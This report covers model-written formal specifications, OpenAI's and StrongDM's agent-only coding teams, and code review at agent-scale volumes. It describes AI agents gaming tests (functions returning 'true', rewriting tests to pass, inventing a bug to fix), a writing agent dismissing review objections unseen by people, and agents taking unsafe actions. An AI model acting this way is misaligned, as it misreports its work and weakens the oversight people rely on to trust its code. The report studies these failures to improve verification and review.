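| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs allowed |
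|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any x | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any x | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Any x | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| No x at all | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last specification has perfect scores for outputs, yet every program meets it because it doesn't require a program to do anything for any input. The third is too strict because it rejects x + 2, but any program that meets it still does what the user asked.

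### Why a successful proof may mean little

A specification can compile and still be impossible to meet. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for a function that returns the longest string in a list, or the first one if there is a tie. Claude's version required every position where the returned string appears in the list to come no later than any position where a longest string appears. In the list ["a", "a"], "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so position 1 would have to come no later than position 0, and no output is acceptable. Anyone trying to prove a program correct for all inputs would run into this contradiction.

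Specifications that are too weak are harder to notice, because they make proofs easier. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications that a Java verifier had accepted. Models wrote nearly all of them, and two older tools produced the rest. About 23% had no postcondition, and in 6% of cases the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 36% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

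One example is a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would have passed. Its precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted the specification because the actual program satisfied it.

Misu and colleagues score the precondition and postcondition separately, so an agent can tell which one to change and whether to tighten or loosen it. With this feedback, Codex, Claude Code and an agent the researchers built all wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, judged by tests they had not seen. A related method alters the program instead of its output. If someone changes a plus to a minus and the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may not constrain that calculation. *MutDafny*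 (2025) adapts this idea to Dafny, starting from 147 kinds of change that researchers proposed for other languages.

### How well do models score?

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, assembled 189 small programming tasks in Lean. Each has a detailed English description, a reference specification and a set of tests, typically 5 correct examples and 12 incorrect ones. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt. It wrote correct code for 72.6% and a valid proof for 4.9%. (VERINA uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri.)

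*CLEVER* (2025) is a stricter test, with 161 problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of short Python tasks. A model must write a Lean specification from the English description, then prove it equivalent to a reference specification that the model could not see while writing its own. The best result in the original evaluation was 3 out of 161.

Much of the difficulty came from the reference specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on CLEVER and compared how often each agent wrote a reasonable specification of the English description with how often it proved that specification equivalent to the reference. An entry counted as a success if the agent succeeded in any of its runs.

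| Model | Reasonable specification | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% |

The agents themselves judged which specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's work. The evidence against the human-written references is stronger. Sosso and colleagues reported that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

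Nair and colleagues describe a reference specification for the area of a triangle in which a misplaced condition made the formula apply only when the base was 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification accepts an area of 999.

For another 13 problems, the English description had a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. To address this, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for up to four readings of each description it had not yet matched. Twenty-four of these problems had sound references, and one of Claude's versions provably matched the reference for only 9 of them. A model that lists several interpretations may therefore still leave out the one the user had in mind.

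The study by Yang and colleagues tests specifications against sample outputs instead of using equivalence proofs. Six models wrote specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant, for all 164 HumanEval problems after seeing both the description and a correct Python program. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every correct output in the tests, about 756 per problem, and could not prove that it accepted any of 10 wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest pass rate, at 28%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 1%.

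Those scores are lower bounds on the quality of the specifications, because a good specification fails if the model cannot find the proofs. Experts spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing specifications for the same problems, but only 30.5% of these passed the tests for correct outputs when the same model did the proofs. Across the six models, most failures were specifications that did not compile, often because the model had confused two of Rocq's number types. For Gemini, the larger problem was proving all the test cases.

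Nair and colleagues combined VERINA and CLEVER into a set of 350 tasks and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on it in four set-ups. On VERINA tasks, 85% to 96% of attempts produced a specification that compiled, compared with 69% to 90% on CLEVER tasks. They also tried to test how the VERINA specifications behaved, but 357 of the 469 recorded failures involved errors in the testing software. Their results therefore don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol gets a specification right.

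I think there is good evidence that strong models can usually formalise short, clear descriptions. The evidence is less informative about ordinary requests, partly because VERINA rewrote vague descriptions to make them precise enough.

### Two readings of the same text

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned the numerical criteria for joining a clinical trial into a Dafny specification. Another model read the same text separately and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program matched the specification.

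With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, they matched for 59% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. The strongest pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, matched for only 34%. The instructions may explain part of this, because Maji told the first model to translate literally and the second to infer what the doctors intended.

In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of criteria extracted from the text, and the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This agreement was weak evidence that the models had understood the trial, because any mistake in the list would have affected both. Disagreement between separate readings is more useful to a person because it identifies passages that need a decision. TiCoder uses disagreement between draft programs in a similar way.

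### Tracing each clause to a requirement

VeriSpecGen tries to make a faulty specification easier to repair by connecting each part to the English requirement behind it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, illustrate it with a request to find the most frequent element in a list:

1. A model splits the request into separate requirements: the list is not empty, no element occurs more often than the result, and a stated rule settles ties.
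2. It writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test belongs to. For the list [1, 2], where the two numbers tie, the rule makes 2 a wrong answer.
3. It drafts a Lean specification with a separate clause for each requirement, and Lean tries to prove whether the draft gives the right verdict on each test. Another model judges any test that Lean can't settle.
4. The draft wrongly accepts 2. Since that test belongs to the rule for ties, the model repairs only that clause.
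5. Once every test passes, the model looks for new examples that might break the specification.

On VERINA, this method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. The model scored 72.2% when it reviewed and revised its own work without tests, and 73.8% when it used tests without tracing them to requirements. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, did worse with either of these simpler methods than with a single attempt, but the full method raised its score from 29.3% to 50.3%.

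However, a model wrote the program that produced the expected outputs in these tests, and that program may share the specification's mistakes. The list of requirements could help a person catch them, since she can read "ties go to the smaller number" without knowing Lean. But someone would still have to check that the Lean clause matches the sentence and that the list includes everything she wanted.

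### Grading against a restaurant's payment system

Specifications can also be graded against a running system. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) uses payment software from the author's restaurant that was written by Claude models. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement.

Dubray ran the software against a simulated payment company and recorded 101 steps, each consisting of an action and the state before and after it. Seven models read the source code and wrote specifications in three formats, with five attempts at each. A specification passed a step if it predicted the recorded state after the action exactly.

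Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in every attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in the simplest format, a plain JavaScript function. Every model got its best score, or tied for its best, in that format. Mistral's flagship model averaged 97% in it, and all five times missed the rule that the software should treat a payment as declined if the payment company approves less than the full amount.

A perfect score means the specification matches the software, including its defects. In two recorded scenarios, the software accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification had to reproduce those steps to score 100%.

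Finding such defects required a separate statement of what the software should do. Dubray based the properties to check on the code's comments and safeguards, for example that a successful charge must never disappear from the restaurant's records. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the system can reach, then searched for violations. The audit found seven gaps. In the most serious, staff cancel a sale while the request to charge the customer is still on its way. The terminal finds nothing to cancel, but the charge then appears and the customer can still tap her card. If she does, she pays for a sale that the till shows as cancelled.

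The whole audit missed another error because the simulated payment company had the same error. When the software accidentally sends a request twice, it looks for the original payment's number in a particular field of the reply. The simulator put the number there, but the real company's test service put it elsewhere. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain knowledge, K, was false. Dubray discovered this only by sending a request to the real service.

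The first repair also issued refunds automatically. The owner rejected this because the till could not restrict refunds to particular employees, so all staff would have been able to issue them. Neither the code nor the records contained that requirement.

Records are better suited to detecting changes. When Dubray ran the old specification against the repaired software, the check failed on exactly the six steps whose behaviour the repair had changed. Such a check would help a team replace a system without changing what it does, as Anthropic did with its Messages API.

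### Is checking less work than writing?

Experts needed several person-weeks to write specifications for 164 short functions, so models save people a lot of drafting. But total effort falls only if people can check a draft faster than they could write one, without missing many more errors.

Reading the formulas doesn't seem reliable enough. Experts missed the empty list in the common-elements example, and half of CLEVER's references were wrong even though people wrote them for a benchmark that depended on them being correct.

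The CLEVER audit suggests a more efficient way to divide the work. The agents looked for faults and supported their claims with arguments or counterexamples, and CLEVER's creators then judged the findings. A person doesn't need to read Lean to see that a triangle with base 2 and height 3 does not have area 999. For small functions with clear descriptions, checking findings like this probably takes less effort than writing the specifications. But if reviewers accept every finding, it is hard to tell how carefully they checked and whether they would have caught a false one.

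The saving is less certain for a system like the restaurant's. The audit and repair took about a day of mostly automated work, but someone had to think to test the real payment service, and the owner had to supply the rule about refunds.

This research mainly lacks direct evidence from human readers. These benchmarks grade specifications with proofs, tests or a model's judgement, so they don't measure how long people take to check a specification or how many errors they miss. TiCoder's participants judged tests rather than formal specifications, and Maoz and Shevrin did not ask whether people could tell when a formula failed to express what they wanted. In a more useful experiment, researchers would ask people to describe a function they need, then give them model-written specifications with planted errors, such as "implies" in place of "if and only if". The researchers could compare how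 many errors people catch, and how long they take, when they read the formula, a plain-language translation or a few examples of what it allows.

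## Two teams that gave up routine human code review

In 2025 two small teams set out to build software by describing and testing its behaviour, without reading most of the code. One team, at OpenAI, worked on an internal desktop application. The other was at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to a company's systems. Both teams described their methods in February 2026.

### A million lines that nobody typed

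Ryan Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025. The engineers had a rule against writing code themselves, so Codex wrote all of it, along with the tests, the documentation and the first version of its own instructions. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the repository held about a million lines five months later. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that building it by hand would have taken ten times as long, but nobody did so for comparison.

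An engineer described a task in a prompt. Codex wrote the change, reviewed it, asked other agents to review it and revised it until those agents approved. People could review a pull request but didn't have to, and Codex often merged its own work.

Lopopolo said in an April 2026 Latent Space interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. In his article, he blames the slow start on an underspecified environment and says Codex was capable enough, but in the interview he also recalled early models that could not put a product feature together.

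When Codex failed, the engineers broke the task into smaller parts, asked what the agent was missing, and had Codex add it. Often the agent was missing a requirement that every engineer on the team took for granted. Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network request with no time limit. He would ask Codex to add the limit and to write into the team's reliability guide that all network requests need one.

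So the specification the team lacked at this stage was mostly the kind that engineers carry in their heads, rather than the kind that customers supply. The work later sped up partly because of better documents and tools, and partly because of a new model. When the engineers returned from their winter holiday and started using GPT-5.2, their output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between 5 and 10, with no other change to the repository.

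### Rules and tools in place of reviewers

The team first put all its guidance for Codex in one large file, but the file left less room for the task and went out of date. The engineers replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to separate documents on the design, the product, current plans and known problems. Automatic checks confirm that the documents link to each other properly, and an agent regularly looks for passages that no longer match the code. Codex had no access to decisions the team made in chat until somebody added them to the repository.

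The engineers also set strict rules for how parts of the program could depend on each other. Each area of the application has the same six layers, running from data types to the user interface, and dependencies may go in only one direction. This can prevent code that stores data, for instance, from relying on code that draws a screen. Codex wrote custom linters, programs that scan code for forbidden patterns, to enforce the rules on every change. When a linter rejects code, the error message includes instructions the agent can use to fix it.

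Other rules cover file sizes, names and the format of logs. Codex must check the structure of data from outside, but it can choose how. With these rules, an engineer states a preference once instead of repeating it in each review.

Most of these rules concern how the program is built. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noticed that they do little to check whether the program works as intended. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), she found no verification of functionality and behaviour in OpenAI's account, and pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

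That criticism is a little too strong. As Codex produced more code, the bottleneck became the time people had to test the application. The team responded by letting Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it, take screenshots, and read its logs and timings. An engineer could ask for startup to take less than 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure it. Codex could also reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, and record a second video showing that it was gone.

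But the agent that makes a change also does much of this checking. That works well for startup time, where the target is a number, but less well for a new screen, which may not suit its users. For new screens, the team relied on acceptance criteria that the engineers derived from user feedback. Lopopolo says little about how the engineers wrote these criteria or how often the criteria turned out to be wrong. In a talk also titled *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo acknowledged that the agents were initially weak at testing the finished application because they lacked the tools and instructions to download and launch it.

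Reviews between agents caused trouble too. At first, the agent that wrote a change accepted every comment from the reviewing agent, and some changes went back and forth without being finished. The team told reviewing agents to favour merging and to raise only fairly serious problems, and it allowed the writing agent to postpone or reject comments. This let the agents finish changes, but it also meant that the writing agent could reject an objection no person had seen.

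### Cleaning up on Fridays

Codex imitates the code it finds in a repository, including the bad parts. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop".

They could not keep this up as output grew. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), pull requests began arriving faster than the team could review them when the third engineer joined. By June 2026 each engineer was merging 70 a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would have about 34 minutes for each, including the time to describe the task. (Tessl puts the starting point at 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own article has 3.5 a day, which would make the increase about fourfold instead of twentyfold.)

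The engineers turned their recurring complaints into written principles. One is to use shared code for common jobs instead of writing a new version each time. Codex now regularly scans the repository for violations and proposes small repairs. Lopopolo reports that most of these repairs take a person less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. The agents take people's approvals and rejections into account in the next round.

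Human review therefore became quicker and moved to other stages. Lopopolo told Latent Space that most of it now happens after merging, when he reads a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling, much as the technical lead of a 500-person organisation might. A person still decides when to prepare a release, and someone must approve a smoke test (a quick check that the main functions work) before the release reaches users.

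Those last checks help explain why the team could be relaxed about merging. If a test failure looks random, the agents often merge anyway and deal with it later, because corrections take little effort and waiting slows the team down. Lopopolo writes that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces less. It would also be riskier for a service that releases every merged change immediately, unlike his team's desktop application.

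### Why StrongDM gave up on ordinary tests

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, formed his team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets out two rules for their "software factory": people must not write code, and people must not review it. He also advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer.

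In October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison saw a demonstration of software that managed users' permissions across several connected services. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

The team began without tests and made little progress. When it added tests, the agents took shortcuts to pass them. McCarthy's example is a function containing only "return true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. In permissions software, this could be disastrous. If a function is meant to decide who may open a file, and its only test uses someone who is allowed to, a version that always returns "true" passes the test and lets everyone open the file.

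More tests would have caught that trick, but McCarthy saw two further problems. An agent can rewrite tests that are stored with the code until they match whatever the code does. And some of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, whose responses vary from run to run, so a test that expects one exact output is too rigid.

### Scenarios and the satisfaction score

The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which describe how somebody would use the software from start to finish. For example, a scenario might describe a contractor who asks in Slack for access to a shared folder, gets a manager's approval for a week, and loses access when the week ends. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to measure how a model handles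 new ones.

Simulated users then work through the scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. McCarthy's measure of quality, which he calls satisfaction, is

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

If the model approves 980 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 98%. This measure suits software with variable output, because two differently worded replies can both count as successes. But it also counts all failures equally. The 20 failures could be late confirmations to the contractor, or cases where the contractor kept access to the folder after the week ended. Only the second is a security hole, but satisfaction is 98% either way.

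The model that judges the runs can also be wrong. If the software fails in 10% of runs and the model misses half of those failures, measured satisfaction is 95% instead of 90%. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour, which makes the measurement more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Keeping scenarios hidden protects against the crudest shortcuts, such as a table of memorised answers, but the protection weakens as the scenarios are reused. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes agents working until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing. If agents keep trying versions until one passes, the result may suit those scenarios better than real users, even though no agent ever read the scenarios. Machine-learning researchers deal with this by keeping a final set of examples that they use only once. StrongDM could do the same with a fresh batch of scenarios, but McCarthy does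 not mention one. He also gives no satisfaction score for any product.

### Working copies of Slack and Okta

Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real Slack would quickly exceed its usage limits, so the team had agents build working copies, which it calls digital twins, of six services: Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive, Google Sheets and Okta, which manages employees' logins. The copies also let the team repeat a test under the same conditions and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live system.

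As Willison understood it, the team gave its agents a service's complete public documentation for programmers and had them build a program that responded the same way as the service, then a simple user interface. Taylor later explained that each copy also had to be fully compatible with the popular software libraries for connecting to that service.

A copy may differ from the real service without anyone noticing, as the simulated payment company did in Dubray's restaurant study. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes a reasonable defence, which is to compare each copy with the live service until the team stops finding differences. But the real service can change later, and compatibility with libraries only shows that the copy handles the requests those libraries make.

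### Where people still used their judgement

| Task | OpenAI's team | StrongDM's team |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what to build | Engineers write prompts and acceptance criteria | Engineers write specifications and scenarios |
| Reviewing code before merging | Mostly agents; people may | Agents only |
| Judging the running software | Agents operate it; a person approves a smoke test before release | A model judges runs against copies of real services |
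| Responding to repeated mistakes | Engineers add a document, tool or rule | Engineers correct the factory |

StrongDM's ban on review applies once people have settled what they want. Its *Techniques* separates interactive work, in which a person is still working out the request, from fully specified work that agents can finish alone. The OpenAI team was less strict about settling the request first. Lopopolo told Tessl that he finds it easier to have an agent produce code, discuss it with the team, and then extract a specification from the version they accept. This fits Swartout and Balzer's argument that specification and implementation are intertwined.

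Writing code did not limit either team for long. OpenAI first lacked written standards, then lacked enough people to try out the application. At StrongDM, the hard part was deciding what would count as evidence that the software worked. Both teams then automated much of the checking, so it is hard to tell whether they eased the bottleneck or stopped noticing it. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani warns that removing review makes a team seem radically faster at first, because review slows everything down.

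### When the builder and the judge make the same mistake

Two days after McCarthy published his account, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objected that the same kind of technology writes StrongDM's software and decides whether it works, so the coding and testing agents may share the blind spots that worried researchers at Dagstuhl. A model that treats a manager's approval as valid until somebody cancels it may write the code that way and then judge it correct.

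Scenarios written by people reduce this risk. If the scenario says that access ends after a week, the judge can check the run against that specific requirement. The risk remains for everything the scenario leaves out, such as what happens to files the contractor has already copied.

In navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (May 2026), Chauhan partly concedes the point. He writes that an agent that writes both the code and its test will "quietly cheat", so the checks must be out of its reach. He wants each pull request to include evidence that the fault occurred before the change and that the same steps succeed after it, along with a note of what is still uncertain. He also wants agents to be free to finish without changing anything, because he has seen agents that were told to fix a nonexistent bug invent one and then repair it.

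Chauhan's essay also gives people a larger role than McCarthy's rules do. He prefers to let obvious changes through and hold risky ones at a checkpoint for a human. He doesn't say whether StrongDM's factory worked this way.

### Who answers for code that nobody has read?

Suppose StrongDM's software lets an intruder into a customer's network because of an error no person saw. Stanford Law School asks whether responsibility lies with the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work.

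A seller could truthfully disclose to a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that the satisfaction score was high enough. The customer would have no standard for judging that score and no established way to audit the copies. Standard contracts still disclaim responsibility for defects in the same words companies used when people wrote and reviewed the code. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty tied to scenario coverage or to the accuracy of its copies, but knows of none that has.

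Chauhan answers that the people who run a factory are "still on the hook for what ships". That is a sensible principle for a team, and it makes clear who should respond when something breaks. But it doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame, or help those people discover a problem before it causes an accident.

The Stanford essay's most serious warning, that nobody will still have the knowledge to explain a failure, is probably overstated. People can still read the code when they need to, and agents can help. On Lopopolo's team, Codex responds to alerts and searches the logs for the cause.

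Lopopolo's experience gives the warning some support, though. He told Latent Space that he has often lost track of what the code looks like. A colleague once installed a small background program to replace the connection that let Codex control the application. Lopopolo was using the codebase at the time and didn't know about the change. The replacement worked better, but he told Tessl that he "found it shocking". His team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to keep everyone informed about the state of the software.

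### What the teams have reported since

Another security company, Delinea, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March, a month after McCarthy described the factory (Delinea, 2026). McCarthy no longer leads the StrongDM team. A conference profile on Sched lists him as the head of a new company, Diffusion, which builds software factories for high-consequence settings.

Chauhan's list of ways a factory can go wrong is the fullest discussion of failure from the StrongDM side. The check may test the wrong thing and approve bad work, or the agent may learn to satisfy the harness instead of the user. A copied service may gradually stop matching the real one. Pull requests that nobody has properly read may pile up, in which case, he writes, "your bottleneck just moved". He gives no incidents or numbers for any of these, so readers cannot tell which ones StrongDM encountered in practice.

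Lopopolo has been more open about problems, such as poor performance for the first dozen users and the reviewing agents that could not agree. In April 2026 he said that models still needed close guidance to turn an idea for a new product into a prototype and to do the hardest restructuring of existing code. He also stressed that his team had started from an empty repository and that its methods would not suit every project.

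Another OpenAI team has since worked under a similar rule. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by Brian Yang about building ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. The team still reviewed pull requests, but in batches. Yang said the problems included low-quality code and unsafe actions by agents, and he advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

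Neither Lopopolo nor McCarthy published defect rates. Lopopolo counts lines and pull requests, and McCarthy counts spending and scenarios per hour. These measure how much the teams did, and a team whose checks missed half its faults could report the same figures. Daily use by OpenAI staff is better evidence, since people tend to complain about or abandon a tool that keeps failing, but it is weak evidence about faults that are rare or that users can't see.

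Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) shows that even a very small team can publish more useful data. It charts monthly merges and hotfixes, which are urgent changes to software already in use. Merges rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. Hotfixes peaked at eight in August, seven of them for defects. In November there were four, one for a defect and three for urgent business changes. The two engineers regularly pay more for running automatic checks than for AI.

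A count of hotfixes includes only the faults that somebody noticed and considered urgent. For permissions software like StrongDM's, the count could stay low for months while a serious fault persisted, because users rarely report having too much access.

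## Code review when agents multiply the volume of code

The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM stopped reading most of their code before merging it. Many other companies still expect a person to approve every change. How much protection that approval gives depends on what reviewers notice and how much code each one has to review.

### What reviewers found when people wrote the code

In 2013 Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird published a study of code review at Microsoft. Developers and managers there mostly said the purpose of review was to find defects. But when the researchers classified several hundred review comments, only about one in eight concerned a defect, and most of those were small, local mistakes. Suggestions for making working code cleaner or easier to read were more common. Reviewers also learned how the software worked and what their colleagues were doing.

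Counting comments understates how much review contributes to safety, since one comment about a security hole may matter more than a hundred about naming. Shane McIntosh and colleagues found that, in three open-source projects, the parts with little participation in review had more defects after release. This association may not be causal, because code that gets little discussion may differ in other ways.

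Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that the median change reviewed at Google was 24 lines long and that the median review took less than four hours from start to finish.

The best-known evidence on larger changes is SmartBear's 2006 analysis of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 to 400 lines, or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. SmartBear sells review software, and nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so the larger ones may have had fewer per line. A later Microsoft study supports the general pattern, though, finding that a smaller share of review comments was useful when a change touched more files.

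Agents can produce much larger changes. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a pull request with 922 changed lines as close to typical for one group of agent-assisted changes at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads the engineers. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than two hours for it, compared with about four minutes for Google's median change.

### Forty-five times as much code

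Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines. But reviewers have to deal with those lines whether or not they are useful, and the essay names human review as a new bottleneck.

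The figures have since risen. Infobae reported that, according to an October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The rise from 80% may partly reflect a change in which code was counted. The 80% figure covered only code merged for production, and Anthropic's leaders had already cited 90% when they included scripts and experimental code.

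If an engineer needed half an hour in 2024 to read the code one colleague wrote in a day, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take 22.5 hours.

Manji cites an October post in which Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day and says that its engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. So the engineers still do some validation, by asking whether a change is a good idea, while automated tests and reviewers do most of the verification. Anthropic has also moved its automated testing to after merging but before deployment.

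### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

An automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed code change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before those bugs reached users.

This is a useful result, because all of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. Anything the reviewer caught would have been an addition to what people and tests already caught. However, the essay leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the reviewer:

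- **The number of bugs.** If Claude caught 10 out of 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%. With 100 out of 300, the range would be about 28% to 39%.
- **False alarms.** At 30,000 changes a day, a reviewer that wrongly objected to 1% of them would produce 300 false alarms daily. Engineers might start ignoring its comments, including the correct ones.
- **What counted as a catch.** People who already know where the bug was may give credit for a vague comment that a busy engineer would have dismissed.

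The test also included only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how many bugs Claude would miss that people catch. It supports adding an automated reviewer, but not removing the human one. Anthropic says that some of the best engineers in the world wrote the faulty code, so the test shows little about how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, which is now most of the code.

Catching a third of escaped bugs would not by itself offset growth on this scale. If code volume rose 45-fold and the number of such bugs per line stayed the same, the remaining two-thirds would be 30 times as many bugs as before, or about five times as many if volume rose eightfold. The real increase is probably smaller, since much of the extra code may be low-risk and agents may make fewer mistakes per line. Anthropic reports that many of its staff consider Claude's code roughly as good as human code,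 but it gives no defect rates.

### How many agent changes does nobody review?

Most public data on agents' pull requests come from AIDev, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. It began with 456,535 GitHub pull requests from five coding agents. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests, which ends on 1 August 2025.

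*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, so about 84% showed no sign of human review.

In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 69.9% of agent changes and 69.2% of human changes had no recorded human review, so the agent figure alone doesn't show a collapse of oversight. The missing record also doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

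Authorship made more difference to what people wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Another 5% to 9% dealt with other automation, such as testing systems. The rest counted as human review, but that category also included comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

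Other studies report very different totals. The following table adds figures from *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agent pull requests with no recorded human review, in projects with at least 100 stars | 84% |
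| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* | Agent pull requests merged with no outside comment or review | 79% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | Closed agent pull requests with no human comment, in projects with at least 500 stars | 11% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged agent pull requests with no human review, mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same, early 2026 | Close to 14% |

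The first three rows all draw on AIDev, so much of the difference between them must come from the choice of projects and the definition of review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the only person to examine about 40% of agent pull requests was the developer who had asked the agent for the change. Agent changes received more independent review than human ones when they counted this developer as an independent reviewer, but less when they counted the developer as the author.

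Comparing similar contributors gives stronger evidence that code written with AI gets less review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* found that, among people and agents without special privileges in a project, 83% of human pull requests and 64% of agent ones received outside review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at merged changes from contributors who owned none of the existing code. No human commented on 87% of the changes they made with AI, compared with 23% of those they made without it.

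The 84% figure is probably out of date. AIDev covers a period when these tools were new, and Codex had been available for less than three months when data collection ended. The last two rows of the table suggest that projects have since begun to review agents' changes about as often as people's, because the rate for human changes was also about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both findings could be right if projects now review more changes but review each one less thoroughly.

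### Acceptance and waiting times

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 pull requests by agents with 6,628 by humans, all from the same group of projects with more than 500 stars.

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Median hours to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 |
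| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 |

The percentages don't add up to 100, presumably because some pull requests were still open. This matters most for Copilot. Maintainers accepted 54% of the Copilot pull requests that had received a decision, compared with 83% of those from people. The Claude Code figures are based on only 101 pull requests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a much higher acceptance rate for Claude Code, 83.8% compared with 91.0% for human changes, with similar review times.

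A pull request can be rejected even when nobody has found fault with the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a manual study of rejected agent pull requests, in which the most common reasons included duplicated work, failing tests and abandonment by reviewers. Abandonment looks more like a shortage of attention than a judgement about quality.

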